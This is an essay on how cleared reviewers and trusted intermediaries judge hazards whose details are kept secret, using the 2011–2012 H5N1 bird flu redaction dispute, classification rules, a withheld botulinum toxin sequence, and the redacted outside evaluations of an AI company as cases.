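# Cleared Reviewers and Trusted Intermediaries for Judging Secret Hazards

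## Why hazard details are kept secret and what a go-between reviewer does

In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee that advises the US government, recommended publishing two papers on bird flu without the methodological details that would let someone repeat the experiments (U.S. government, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). Three months later, after receiving revised manuscripts, the members voted unanimously to communicate one paper in full and 12 to 6 to communicate the other after further scientific review (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

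Between those two dates, the public had no good way to check whether the board was right, because the evidence for its judgment was the same material the board wanted to keep out of print.

Some dangers are worth debating, but their details would help someone cause them. This problem arises in biology, in weapons and intelligence work, and more recently in artificial intelligence. A government body, company or laboratory (the holder) has the evidence and controls access to it. The holder lets a few intermediaries examine the evidence and report a conclusion, or verdict, to everyone else. Those people must then decide how much to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence behind it.

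### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, whether the information causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. Errors and lies also hurt people, but they can be corrected with accurate information, which is itself the source of the risk in an information hazard.

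Three of the hazards Bostrom catalogues are relevant to secret review. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once people know that a fission bomb is possible, for example, a capable developer may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already published, because an attacker has too many options to search through, and pointing out an especially potent one shortens the search.

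Redaction, or removing passages before a document is released, works well only against the first of these. Cutting the methods from a paper withholds the instructions but still reveals that the thing can be done. The bird flu board accepted this, since it wanted the general conclusions in print. Attention hazard is worse for a reviewer, because announcing that a document is too dangerous to publish draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that he thinks is rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

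Even so, Bostrom thinks that in many cases people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist, rather than keep the information secret, because its benefits outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. So when something is called an information hazard, someone still has to see the information and weigh its benefits against its harms before deciding whether to withhold it.

### Three reasons for withholding

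The most discussed reason for keeping hazard details secret is that an attacker could use them. To check such a claim, a reviewer has to know the field well enough to judge whether the withheld passage would help an attacker, how much, and whether the attacker could find the same information in a library.

Intelligence agencies often worry instead about exposing their sources. A report's content may be harmless or already widely suspected, while its wording shows that the agency has an informant in a certain ministry or can read a certain government's cables. Scientific expertise, such as a virologist's, is of little help in checking such a report. The public needs someone who can examine where the report came from, judge whether the source is reliable, and pass on that judgment without exposing the source. This is awkward because readers would want to know where a claim came from before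 believing it.

Firms also keep hazard details secret to protect a commercial advantage. Bostrom uses the term "intellectual property hazard" for the risk that one firm obtains another's intellectual property and weakens the owner's competitive position. The direct harm falls on the company, not the public, so the reviewer has to decide whether the firm's loss justifies not telling people about a risk to them. That is more a question of fairness than of danger, and technical skill won't answer it. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no ties to a competitor can at least read the material without causing the loss.

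The three reasons are hard to tell apart in practice, because a holder can cite misuse while acting on commercial advantage, and the reader of the censored document sees the same gap either way. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives both reasons in one sentence of *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors "or is commercially sensitive". That is candid, but an outsider still can't tell which reason applies to which fact.

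A harder case came three weeks later with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

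That explanation may reflect a concern for safety, since if very fast AI progress is dangerous, so is giving every laboratory the means to go faster. It may also reflect a company's ordinary wish not to help its competitors. Both are probably true, and it would be surprising if a company in this position felt only the first, but readers can't tell from the explanation how much each mattered. The evaluators had read the redacted passages and were better placed to judge, but they add that some of the redactions are hard even to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked them to leave out.

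Holders also keep details secret to avoid embarrassment, though they rarely cite this motive. Bostrom lists embarrassment among his information hazards because disclosure can damage a reputation. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on privacy.

### Classified and merely confidential

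President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls and that falls under one of eight headings, such as weapons of mass destruction or intelligence sources and methods. They must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. They classify the information as Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

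To read such material, a person needs a security clearance, which is an agency's finding that he or she is eligible for access. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The executive branch, which holds the information, decides whether the person requires that particular information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. Wanting to inform the public is not in itself a government function, so a scientist with a Top Secret clearance who suspects that an agency has made a mistake may not see the relevant material until an agency gives them a task that involves reading it. Officials can waive the need-to-know requirement for historians and some former senior officials, but only if the agency that produced the information agrees in writing.

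Officials may not always keep to the limits on classification. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, argues that most classification decisions are subjective, and that the CIA not unusually overrules the State Department's approval of a document for release. Harper is campaigning for reform, which is a reason to discount her argument somewhat, but the figures she gives make the system harder to defend. The last government-wide count, for 2017, recorded 58,501 original decisions to classify something and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone carries an existing classification over into a new document. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each new judgment about damage. The oversight office then stopped reporting totals because the agencies' data were so poor, so nobody can say what share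 of official secrets would pass the order's own tests.

All of that concerns government information. A company's training methods or a university's unpublished data are usually confidential only in the everyday sense, not in the sense of "Confidential", the lowest official classification level. A reader of such material needs the owner's permission and generally has to sign a contract, but needs no clearance. The order's limits don't apply either. A company can keep a document secret to hold off competitors, and often does so for that reason. Officials have to set a date on which classification ends, normally within 25 years, and people who think officials have classified something improperly can take the matter to an appeals panel. The order doesn't require a company to set an end date for its secrets or give outsiders a way to appeal them.

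A single scheme can also involve both kinds of secrecy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Developers may volunteer their frontier models, the most capable of the day, for government inspection before release, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. An outsider who wanted to know how dangerous such a model is could find that the test is classified and the model is covered by a nondisclosure agreement, and permission to see one would not automatically include the other.

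### The case for a go-between, and the objection

When a decision depends on a real hazard whose details are secret, there are two obvious options without an intermediary, and neither is attractive. Someone could publish the evidence, but a recipe released by mistake can't be withdrawn, whereas withheld details can still be published later, as the bird flu board's change of mind shows. Or everyone could trust whoever holds the evidence, who also has the most to lose from an unwelcome answer. Bostrom mentions a third option, investing less in discovering dangerous information. That is worth considering early on, but it doesn't help once the evidence exists.

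An intermediary offers a middle way, provided they can publicly disagree with the holder of the secret. METR did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have struggled to make that case.

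The basic objection is that the public still has to trust somebody. It now relies on the reviewers instead of the holder, and it can't check either of them without seeing the evidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks outside evaluators of AI have valuable work to do, but worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. An auditor normally compares a claim with a standard. Cotra argues that companies seldom make claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems that are structured enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. A reviewer in that situation supplies judgment, and she doubts that a field can develop safety standards from judgments whose grounds nobody else can examine.

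How much this matters depends on the question the reviewers have to answer. If the question is definite, such as whether a laboratory has a certain pathogen in its freezer, two competent people would very likely give the same answer, so little is lost when only one of them looks. A wider argument among experts would do the most good when the evidence is ambiguous, and secrecy prevents that argument. METR concedes that much of the redacted material on research acceleration had multiple plausible interpretations. Well-informed people can also disagree about the same manuscript, as they did in the 12-to-6 vote on the second bird flu paper.

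A less polite form of the objection draws on Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes as saying that access to deeper secrets brings status in a culture of secrecy and is the main source of power for many insiders. Kantrowitz was writing about insiders in general, but a reviewer whose standing depends on having seen what others have not, and who needs the holder's goodwill to see more, must feel some of the same attraction to access. This is a reason for suspicion, not evidence that any particular reviewer has slanted a verdict.

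### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Evidence goes from the holder to the intermediary, and a verdict goes from the intermediary to the public, often by way of the holder again, who may strike things out. "Independent experts have reviewed it" could describe almost any version of this, including some that are close to worthless. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who chooses the reviewers?
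2. What do they see?
3. What may they say?
4. What can they change?

The holder of the secret very often chooses who reviews it. For classified material, this follows from the need-to-know rule. Anthropic also selects its own evaluators, though it has published criteria for them, including that they hold no equity in the company.

The second and third questions can conflict, and METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 report allows an unusually clean comparison. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it removed nothing. The assessment of research acceleration followed a couple of weeks later. The evaluators saw far more for that one, but most of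 the best evidence went unpublished. Two reviews of one company don't establish a pattern, but a reviewer who sees more will also see more that the holder wants to keep secret. For the later assessment, METR also had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. A holder gives up little by granting that right, and without it a reader might not know that anything was missing.

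Reviewers can often change very little. The bird flu board's advice was non-binding, and the US health department could only pass it on to the authors and journal editors as a request. The June 2026 order on AI creates no power to require a licence or clearance before a model's release, so government testers who found something alarming could not use it to hold the model back. Reviewers in this position have to persuade someone else to act, using only the evidence the holder lets them repeat.

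## The US biosecurity board that read the unredacted bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had existed for six years before it advised anyone to hold back part of a scientific paper. It grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001, after which Congress asked the US National Academies how to deal with dual-use research, which is legitimate research that could also be used to do harm. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds medical research, manages the board and occasionally sends it a worrying paper. The first two papers, in 2005, were about reviving the 1918 Spanish flu virus, and the board recommended publishing both in full.

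The most detailed account of what happened with bird flu is Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which *Nature* first ran in May 2012. NIH's position was awkward from the start because it had also paid for the experiments. Experts it convened in 2006 had asked for research into how bird flu might come to spread from person to person, and NIH then commissioned several projects, including the two that the board later considered. One of those experts, the virologist Robert Webster, recalls that they paid close attention to laboratory safety but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

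### What the two studies showed

The H5N1 bird flu virus seldom infects people and spreads between them even more rarely. It has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but scientists dispute that figure because it leaves out infected people who never see a doctor (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Until 2011 nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread easily among mammals.

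Two groups made viruses from H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, led a group that combined part of H5N1 with a less dangerous flu virus. Neither study could show what would happen in humans. Neither group had designed its experiments to measure how deadly the new viruses were, which later caused a good deal of trouble.

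Fouchier described his results in ominous terms at a meeting in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

### Five and a half weeks, then a unanimous vote

The board reviewed these papers because the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, asked for its advice. Susan Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge and board member, recounts in *H5N1* that somebody had shown the manuscripts to the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to the department.

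On 12 October 2011, eight of the board's members began receiving the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

The members held "Secret" security clearances, according to Holtcamp, but the manuscripts were not classified. The members had sworn to keep them confidential. Ehrlich attributes the secrecy to the biosecurity risk and to the authors' and publishers' interest in not having the results come out early.

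The members judged the danger mostly from the written manuscripts, though they also talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka. Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, points out in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014) that they made no site visits and held no in-depth interviews with the teams who had done the experiments. The board wanted to know whether a stranger could repeat the work, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. If the experiments needed a lot of it, the manuscripts would have helped a stranger less than they appeared to.

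Vogel also found that the main intelligence units responsible for judging biological threats had no access to the manuscripts or the board's discussions. Intelligence agencies became involved only after the board issued its first recommendation, so the members had judged what an attacker could do with the papers without much help from intelligence analysts.

Some board members worried at first about redaction. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, was very uncomfortable with it because he thought it a slippery slope, but the data and the expert analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were published.

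On 21 November the members agreed unanimously that the papers should be redacted and that the missing methods and data should go only to approved scientists and health officials (a sharing plan that failed). Both journals agreed to the department's request, but *Science*, which had Fouchier's paper, did so on the condition that the government write a plan for sharing the missing details with scientists who needed them. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in the most contentious kind of H5N1 research.

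### A second set of readers in Geneva

On 16 and 17 February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the two papers. According to the WHO's report, which appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the participants read both the full and the redacted versions under strict security. The meeting was therefore close to a second opinion, from a different group, on the same secret evidence.

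The group came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It agreed that redaction was not viable for these papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results. It preferred full publication after a delay, during which the authorities would review laboratory safety and explain the research to the public. Some participants added that redaction wouldn't hide much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

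Two people held out against full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). They were Paul Keim, the US board's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded the studies. (CIDRAP News belongs to a research centre that Osterholm directs, so it was covering a dispute in which its own director took a side.)

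The make-up of the two groups probably explains part of the difference. The US board included biologists, doctors, and people from law and national security, whereas most of those in Geneva were academic flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. Editors from the two journals also took part. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the large number of scientists and the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples would seem to weight the Geneva group against restrictions. He said that how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society, not for experts "who have a horse in the race".

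The WHO had also asked a narrower question, telling participants to find practical solutions for access to the findings and handling of the viruses, not to debate the broader social concerns. If the board was asking whether publication was too dangerous, and the Geneva group was asking what anyone could realistically do with two finished manuscripts, they could disagree about publication without disagreeing much about the virus.

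### Two days in Bethesda

The US government then asked its own board to review the papers again. The members met on 29 March at NIH's campus in Bethesda, Maryland, while about 60 officials, administrators and non-voting members looked on. They had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence. They later heard from both authors, and reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours.

The board also heard from influenza experts, journal editors and security specialists. It received unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and evolving in the field, and a classified security briefing. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up a system for releasing the details selectively.

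All 18 voting members present wanted Kawaoka's paper published in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications. Fouchier had told them about a further result that wasn't in the manuscript, and the NSABB majority asked that the paper contain no additional information that would help anyone build a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals.

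### What changed the majority's mind

*H5N1 Insiders Speak Out*, by Luiggi, reports that when the government asked for the second look, it said the revised papers contained both new data and clarifications of older data. The most important change seems to have been the clarification that Fouchier's altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) quotes a statement by Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, explaining that the virus had killed ferrets only when researchers dosed them directly with extremely large amounts.

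Fouchier's laboratory already knew this, but it had not been clear to everyone who read the first manuscript, even though the board had spoken to Fouchier before its November vote. The first verdict may therefore have rested partly on a misunderstanding. A larger group of flu specialists might have cleared it up sooner, which is a drawback of keeping the group of readers small.

But the clarification did not settle how dangerous the virus was. The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority read the same revised manuscript and thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be both. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data to convince him that the mutant viruses were less virulent than the strains they came from. Both sides' facts could be true, since a virus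 could fail to kill ferrets that caught it from a neighbour and still be as virulent as the strain it came from. Keim said afterwards that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about this uncertainty.

The new, unpublished field data suggested a benefit of publishing, since knowing about particular mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority accepted that this might help eventually but doubted that it would soon, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to spot a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. Experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had similarly told Osterholm that the data would not fundamentally change their work in affected countries without major new resources.

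The board also said that a new federal policy on dual-use research had informed its advice. The policy requires funding agencies to screen projects involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it would have caught the two H5N1 studies had it existed when the researchers first proposed them. But it could not make two finished manuscripts less dangerous. By Ehrlich's account, the government issued the policy at the end of the meeting's first day, so members had little time to study it. At most, it could reassure them that the next such case would come up earlier, and it was probably the least important of the three influences.

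The loss of redaction as a middle option mattered more. After Collins and others described the obstacles to it, the members understood that they could only recommend publishing a paper in full or not at all. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to get the details to those who needed them and no agency was willing to take on the job. Keim and several other members said after the vote that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data.

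This can't be the whole explanation either. In November the members had judged that publishing the papers in full would do more harm than good. Anyone who still believed that in March, and who could no longer choose redaction, should have voted to publish nothing. The 12 must also have come to think the papers were less dangerous or more useful, or have decided that suppressing them entirely would do harm they had not considered, such as damaging international cooperation on flu.

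The clarified data probably lowered many members' estimate of the danger, and the loss of redaction as an option then probably led those who would have published most of the work to support publishing all of it. Outsiders can't tell how many votes each factor changed, because the discussion was closed, only a few members have explained their votes, and the official reasons don't help much. In its report, the NSABB urged the government to build a system for controlled access, but it did not explain that the lack of one had left members with an all-or-nothing choice. The public learned that from members who talked to reporters.

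### Osterholm's letter and NIH's reply

On 12 April, Osterholm wrote a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who ran the board, and somebody leaked it. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he believed the choice of agenda and speakers "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought officials wanted a way out of an awkward position more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits.

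He complained that the experts who told the board how easily someone could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the decision would affect them too. He also said that nobody from frontline surveillance was there to test the claim that publication would help surveillance, and that nobody presented data on whether the findings would help with vaccines.

Osterholm was harshest about the classified briefing, which he called one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard. He said it had not covered the risk that irresponsible scientists would copy the experiments without proper precautions, or that extremists would release such a virus among pigs to disrupt farming. He had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years and believed the briefing had influenced many of his colleagues, the *Nature* journalist Brendan Maher reported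 in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

Patterson replied on 25 April, as CIDRAP News reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She denied that NIH had designed the agenda to produce anything other than a rigorous scientific discussion. She said her staff had sent the members a draft eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She argued that the board consisted of impartial experts, who had discussed at length whether the papers would immediately help someone do harm. She added that Osterholm had presented some of the views he said were missing.

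Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested outside experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. The two letters don't show who is right, though emails presumably would. Patterson was less convincing on surveillance. She said it had been represented by a US agriculture official and Keiji Fukuda, the WHO's assistant director-general for health security. Fukuda had announced the Geneva group's preference for full publication a few weeks earlier, so his presence does little to answer Osterholm's complaint about one-sidedness.

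Patterson said she was not allowed to discuss the details of the briefing. She said that people from several agencies had given it, and that many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful". She and Osterholm could both be right, because a briefing might cover terrorist groups and hostile governments thoroughly but leave out careless laboratories. But Osterholm named what he thought was missing, while Patterson relied on other members' approval, and the secrecy rules prevented her from offering better evidence.

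Two other dissenters shared some of Osterholm's concerns. Ehrlich said his letter made "very valid points". Relman felt the process was unbalanced and that he had not had enough time to assess some of the new data, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Two days does look short compared with the five and a half weeks of discussion before the first vote. It counts somewhat against Osterholm that all of these critics had lost the vote, and that a third of the voting members dissented despite any pressure from the agenda. He voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full.

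The funding connection also worried people on the winning side. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, was asked to advise an agency that funds much of his field. He admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending the agency, but said he followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea that his institute would retaliate against members for their votes "preposterous".

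### Why secrecy came too late

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought that nobody should have funded the experiments, but he considered the board's reversal a practical decision. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that much of the information was already public, that the rest would probably leak, and that information not classified from the start can't be classified later.

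By March 2012 the manuscripts had passed through two research groups, two journals and their peer reviewers, a board with dozens of members and advisers, and the meeting in Geneva. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference. Nuclear weapons research, by contrast, mostly takes place inside a system of clearances from the start. Also, one of the two laboratories was Dutch, and the US government can't classify research that belongs to another country. The Dutch government considered using its export controls to stop Fouchier's paper.

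Osterholm and Ebright agreed that information can't be recalled once it has got out. Osterholm took this as a reason to withhold the papers while there was still time, but Ebright concluded that it was already too late. Ebright had the stronger argument about these two manuscripts, but his maxim applies less well to a result that only one laboratory knows.

Fouchier's unpublished finding was of that kind, and keeping it out of the paper was still possible. But it was only partly secret, because Osterholm's letter complaining about the handling of an information hazard mentioned it. After the letter leaked, anyone could read that the finding existed and roughly what it had achieved. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that the finding sounded like the information the board wanted left out, though Osterholm would not confirm this.

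The March 2012 policy tried to fix this by looking for risks before experiments begin. Agencies that find a serious risk in a project can ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse to fund it. Ebright called the policy a tremendous step forward but saw a large weakness in it, because agencies would review projects they were funding themselves and nobody independent would check the results. Such an early review is likely to involve fewer outsiders than the board's late one did.

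### What the public could see

The public first heard of the board's advice on 20 December 2011, a month after the members had agreed on it. The U.S. government's press statement described the recommendation and the fear of misuse, but gave no vote count. At the end of January, the members disclosed in a *Science* article that their decision had been unanimous, and called the potential risk to the public unusually high. They could not say what in the manuscripts had persuaded them, so outsiders had little by which to judge the advice except the members' qualifications and their agreement with one another.

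Outsiders had more information for judging the Geneva meeting, because the WHO published the list of participants as well as their conclusions. Sandman could point out, without seeing the manuscripts, that a meeting full of flu researchers might lean towards publishing flu research.

After the March vote, the NSABB (2012) published a short statement with both vote counts and two main reasons: the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and new evidence had emerged that they could help surveillance. The statement did not describe the new evidence or mention the classified briefing. It also left out the minority's reasons, so all the public knew about the disagreement was the 12-to-6 count.

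That changed in mid-April. Osterholm's letter became public on Friday, April 13, and that weekend the government released the board's fuller report, which set out both sides' arguments and acknowledged the briefing. The report was much better than the statement because readers could now see that the members disagreed about whether Fouchier's virus was dangerous, as well as about how to balance risk and benefit. A week later, Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the advice (Collins 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Patterson's letter reached the press in early May, after NIH gave it to a Senate committee.

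Leaks were an unreliable substitute for disclosure. Ehrlich complains that some misrepresented the discussions, and that members could not correct the errors without breaking their promise of confidentiality. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) got even a public fact wrong, reporting the vote on Fouchier's paper as 18 to six.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier's followed in *Science*, in a free issue devoted to H5N1. The blog Emptywheel went too far in concluding that the board's fears had been entirely unfounded. A paper can be dangerous even if no one has misused it yet, and the journals printed revised manuscripts, not the ones that had alarmed the board in October. The revisions were largely explanatory, so the difference may be small, but readers can't use the published papers to check exactly what the members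 saw when they voted for redaction.

Publication let any virologist examine the question that had divided the board, how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, without relying on the 12 members or the six. Readers still could not check the classified briefing for themselves, because they had Osterholm's and Patterson's descriptions of it but no transcript to compare them with.

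## Confidential peer review and controlled access to withheld data

The bird flu board could only advise, so a journal editor made the final decision on whether to publish each paper, as is usual outside classified work. An editor is often the last person who can keep a hazardous detail out of a paper, and has to rely mostly on the ordinary tools of peer review.

In ordinary review, an editor sends an unpublished manuscript to a few specialists, who keep it confidential and advise on whether the work is sound. Editors choose them for their knowledge of the subject, not of terrorism, but they can still notice a hazard. In an article that the National Academies reprinted, members of the biosecurity board partly credited the journals' reviewers with spotting that the bird flu experiments could be misused. Gottron and Shea (2012) write in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security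 Risks*, a report for the US Congress, that NIH, the funder, did not realise this until the researchers submitted their manuscripts.

### What the editors agreed in 2003

The editors of many leading journals set out a common approach to such papers in the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *PNAS* and an official from the US nuclear weapons agency. They agreed that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case it "should be modified, or not be published" (quoted in Sturloni). They also accepted a duty to publish work in enough detail for others to reproduce it, as Hagmann reported at the time in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*.

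Those two commitments conflict in the hard cases, because nobody can usually reproduce a paper's results without the dangerous method. The signatories left each editor to decide which should take priority. Hagmann adds that some people saw the statement as an attempt to head off heavy-handed regulation, which the US government was then considering. That helps to explain why the editors wrote a voluntary policy with no penalties, though it doesn't make them insincere.

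An editor can refuse a paper, ask for cuts, or bring in extra reviewers to look at security. For Kawaoka's paper, *Nature* commissioned an independent assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then said they would not consider redacting key details, or limiting them to selected readers, in future. The editors of *Science* wanted an international system for restricting details in this way. Both journals had signed up to the 2003 statement.

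Editors have much less control over what happens outside their own journals. Gottron and Shea point out that an author can take a rejected paper to a foreign journal or circulate it without a journal. The government has little control over editors. It can bar publication of basic research only by classifying it. The health department had tried to sway a journal once before the bird flu dispute, over a botulinum paper, but *PNAS* published the paper anyway in 2005.

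### The bird flu details that nobody could deliver

Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that *Nature* and *Science* had agreed to redact only if the US government found a way to send the missing details to people who needed them. By the end of March 2012, the government was telling the board that this couldn't be done.

One obstacle was that nobody had decided who would vet applicants. The experts the WHO gathered in Geneva asked what criteria applicants would have to meet, which organisation would be in charge, and how it would deliver the details securely, but they had no answers that anyone could put into practice quickly. Gottron and Shea also raise the question of how to handle a scientist who passed the details on or later published research that built on them. Journals were poorly placed to control access, since their business is distributing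 information and they have little experience of judging which subscribers to trust.

Export-control law was another obstacle, and it applied because the researchers tried to be careful. US export rules cover technical information as well as equipment, and a breach can mean a fine or prison. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share the results openly. WUTC's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the two groups lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, and both US and Dutch controls applied. The researchers could no longer freely discuss the work with colleagues overseas. Under the US rules, even sharing controlled information with a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export.

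The government's planned arrangement for sharing the details with health officials around the world made it potentially illegal to send them abroad without a licence. For the board's second meeting, both governments had to issue special licences before the international experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies afterwards. In early April, after the board had voted for publication, Fouchier apologised to a London audience because he still could not discuss his work in detail. He had not yet sent *Science* his revised manuscript, because the Dutch government wanted to stop the journal from acquiring a US constitutional right to publish it.

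Collins told the board that freedom-of-information law was a further worry. If a health ministry received the details, its country's citizens might be able to request them. The United States could promise to keep the details confidential itself, but it could not change another country's disclosure laws in a few weeks.

Ebright expected the details to leak, and the Geneva group also doubted that anyone could keep them confidential among laboratories in many countries. Scientists routinely share early results at seminars and conferences. But the plan needed those laboratories. Restricting access to a handful of people would have protected the details better but done little for flu surveillance.

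I don't think this shows that controlled access is impossible. Gottron and Shea thought enough federal money might overcome the difficulties, since the government already vets researchers who want to handle certain dangerous pathogens. Even the NSABB members who voted against Fouchier's paper agreed with the majority that a sharing system was badly needed. But in April 2014 Casadevall, the board member who had been wary of redaction, said scientists still had no agreed way of handling such findings. He was speaking about another case, which NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) had uncovered.

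### The toxin called type H

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. Until 2013 scientists recognised seven types, A to G, and had antitoxins against all of them. That October, Stephen Arnon's laboratory at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, from a baby with botulism. The researchers called it type H because none of the seven antitoxins neutralised it in tests on mice, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

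Arnon asked to leave the toxin's gene sequence out of the two papers, in case someone used it to make a poison with no antidote. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put sequences in a public database, but its editors made an exception.

One of the journal's reviewers advised against this. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but thought that a paper about a new gene was of little use to medicine or biodefence without the gene. The reviewer preferred to wait a year or two for a countermeasure and then publish everything. Fouchier made a similar argument to Scientific American, adding that laboratories elsewhere could not use the papers to recognise the new strain. California replied that even partial information would help with diagnosis and treatment.

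The case for secrecy rested on the claim that existing antitoxins didn't work. Another laboratory needed the bacterium to test that claim, and would also have wanted the sequence to find out whether the toxin was really new. Arnon controlled both. His co-authors, two of whom worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, may also have had the sequence, but people who wanted to check the work independently did not.

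They included the agencies responsible for the country's antitoxin supply. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met officials from the CDC, NIH, the Defense Department and the FBI, and an army scientist at the meeting recalls that everyone from the government wanted the strain. That September an NIH official wrote to Arnon that if all he could expect was more letters, he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

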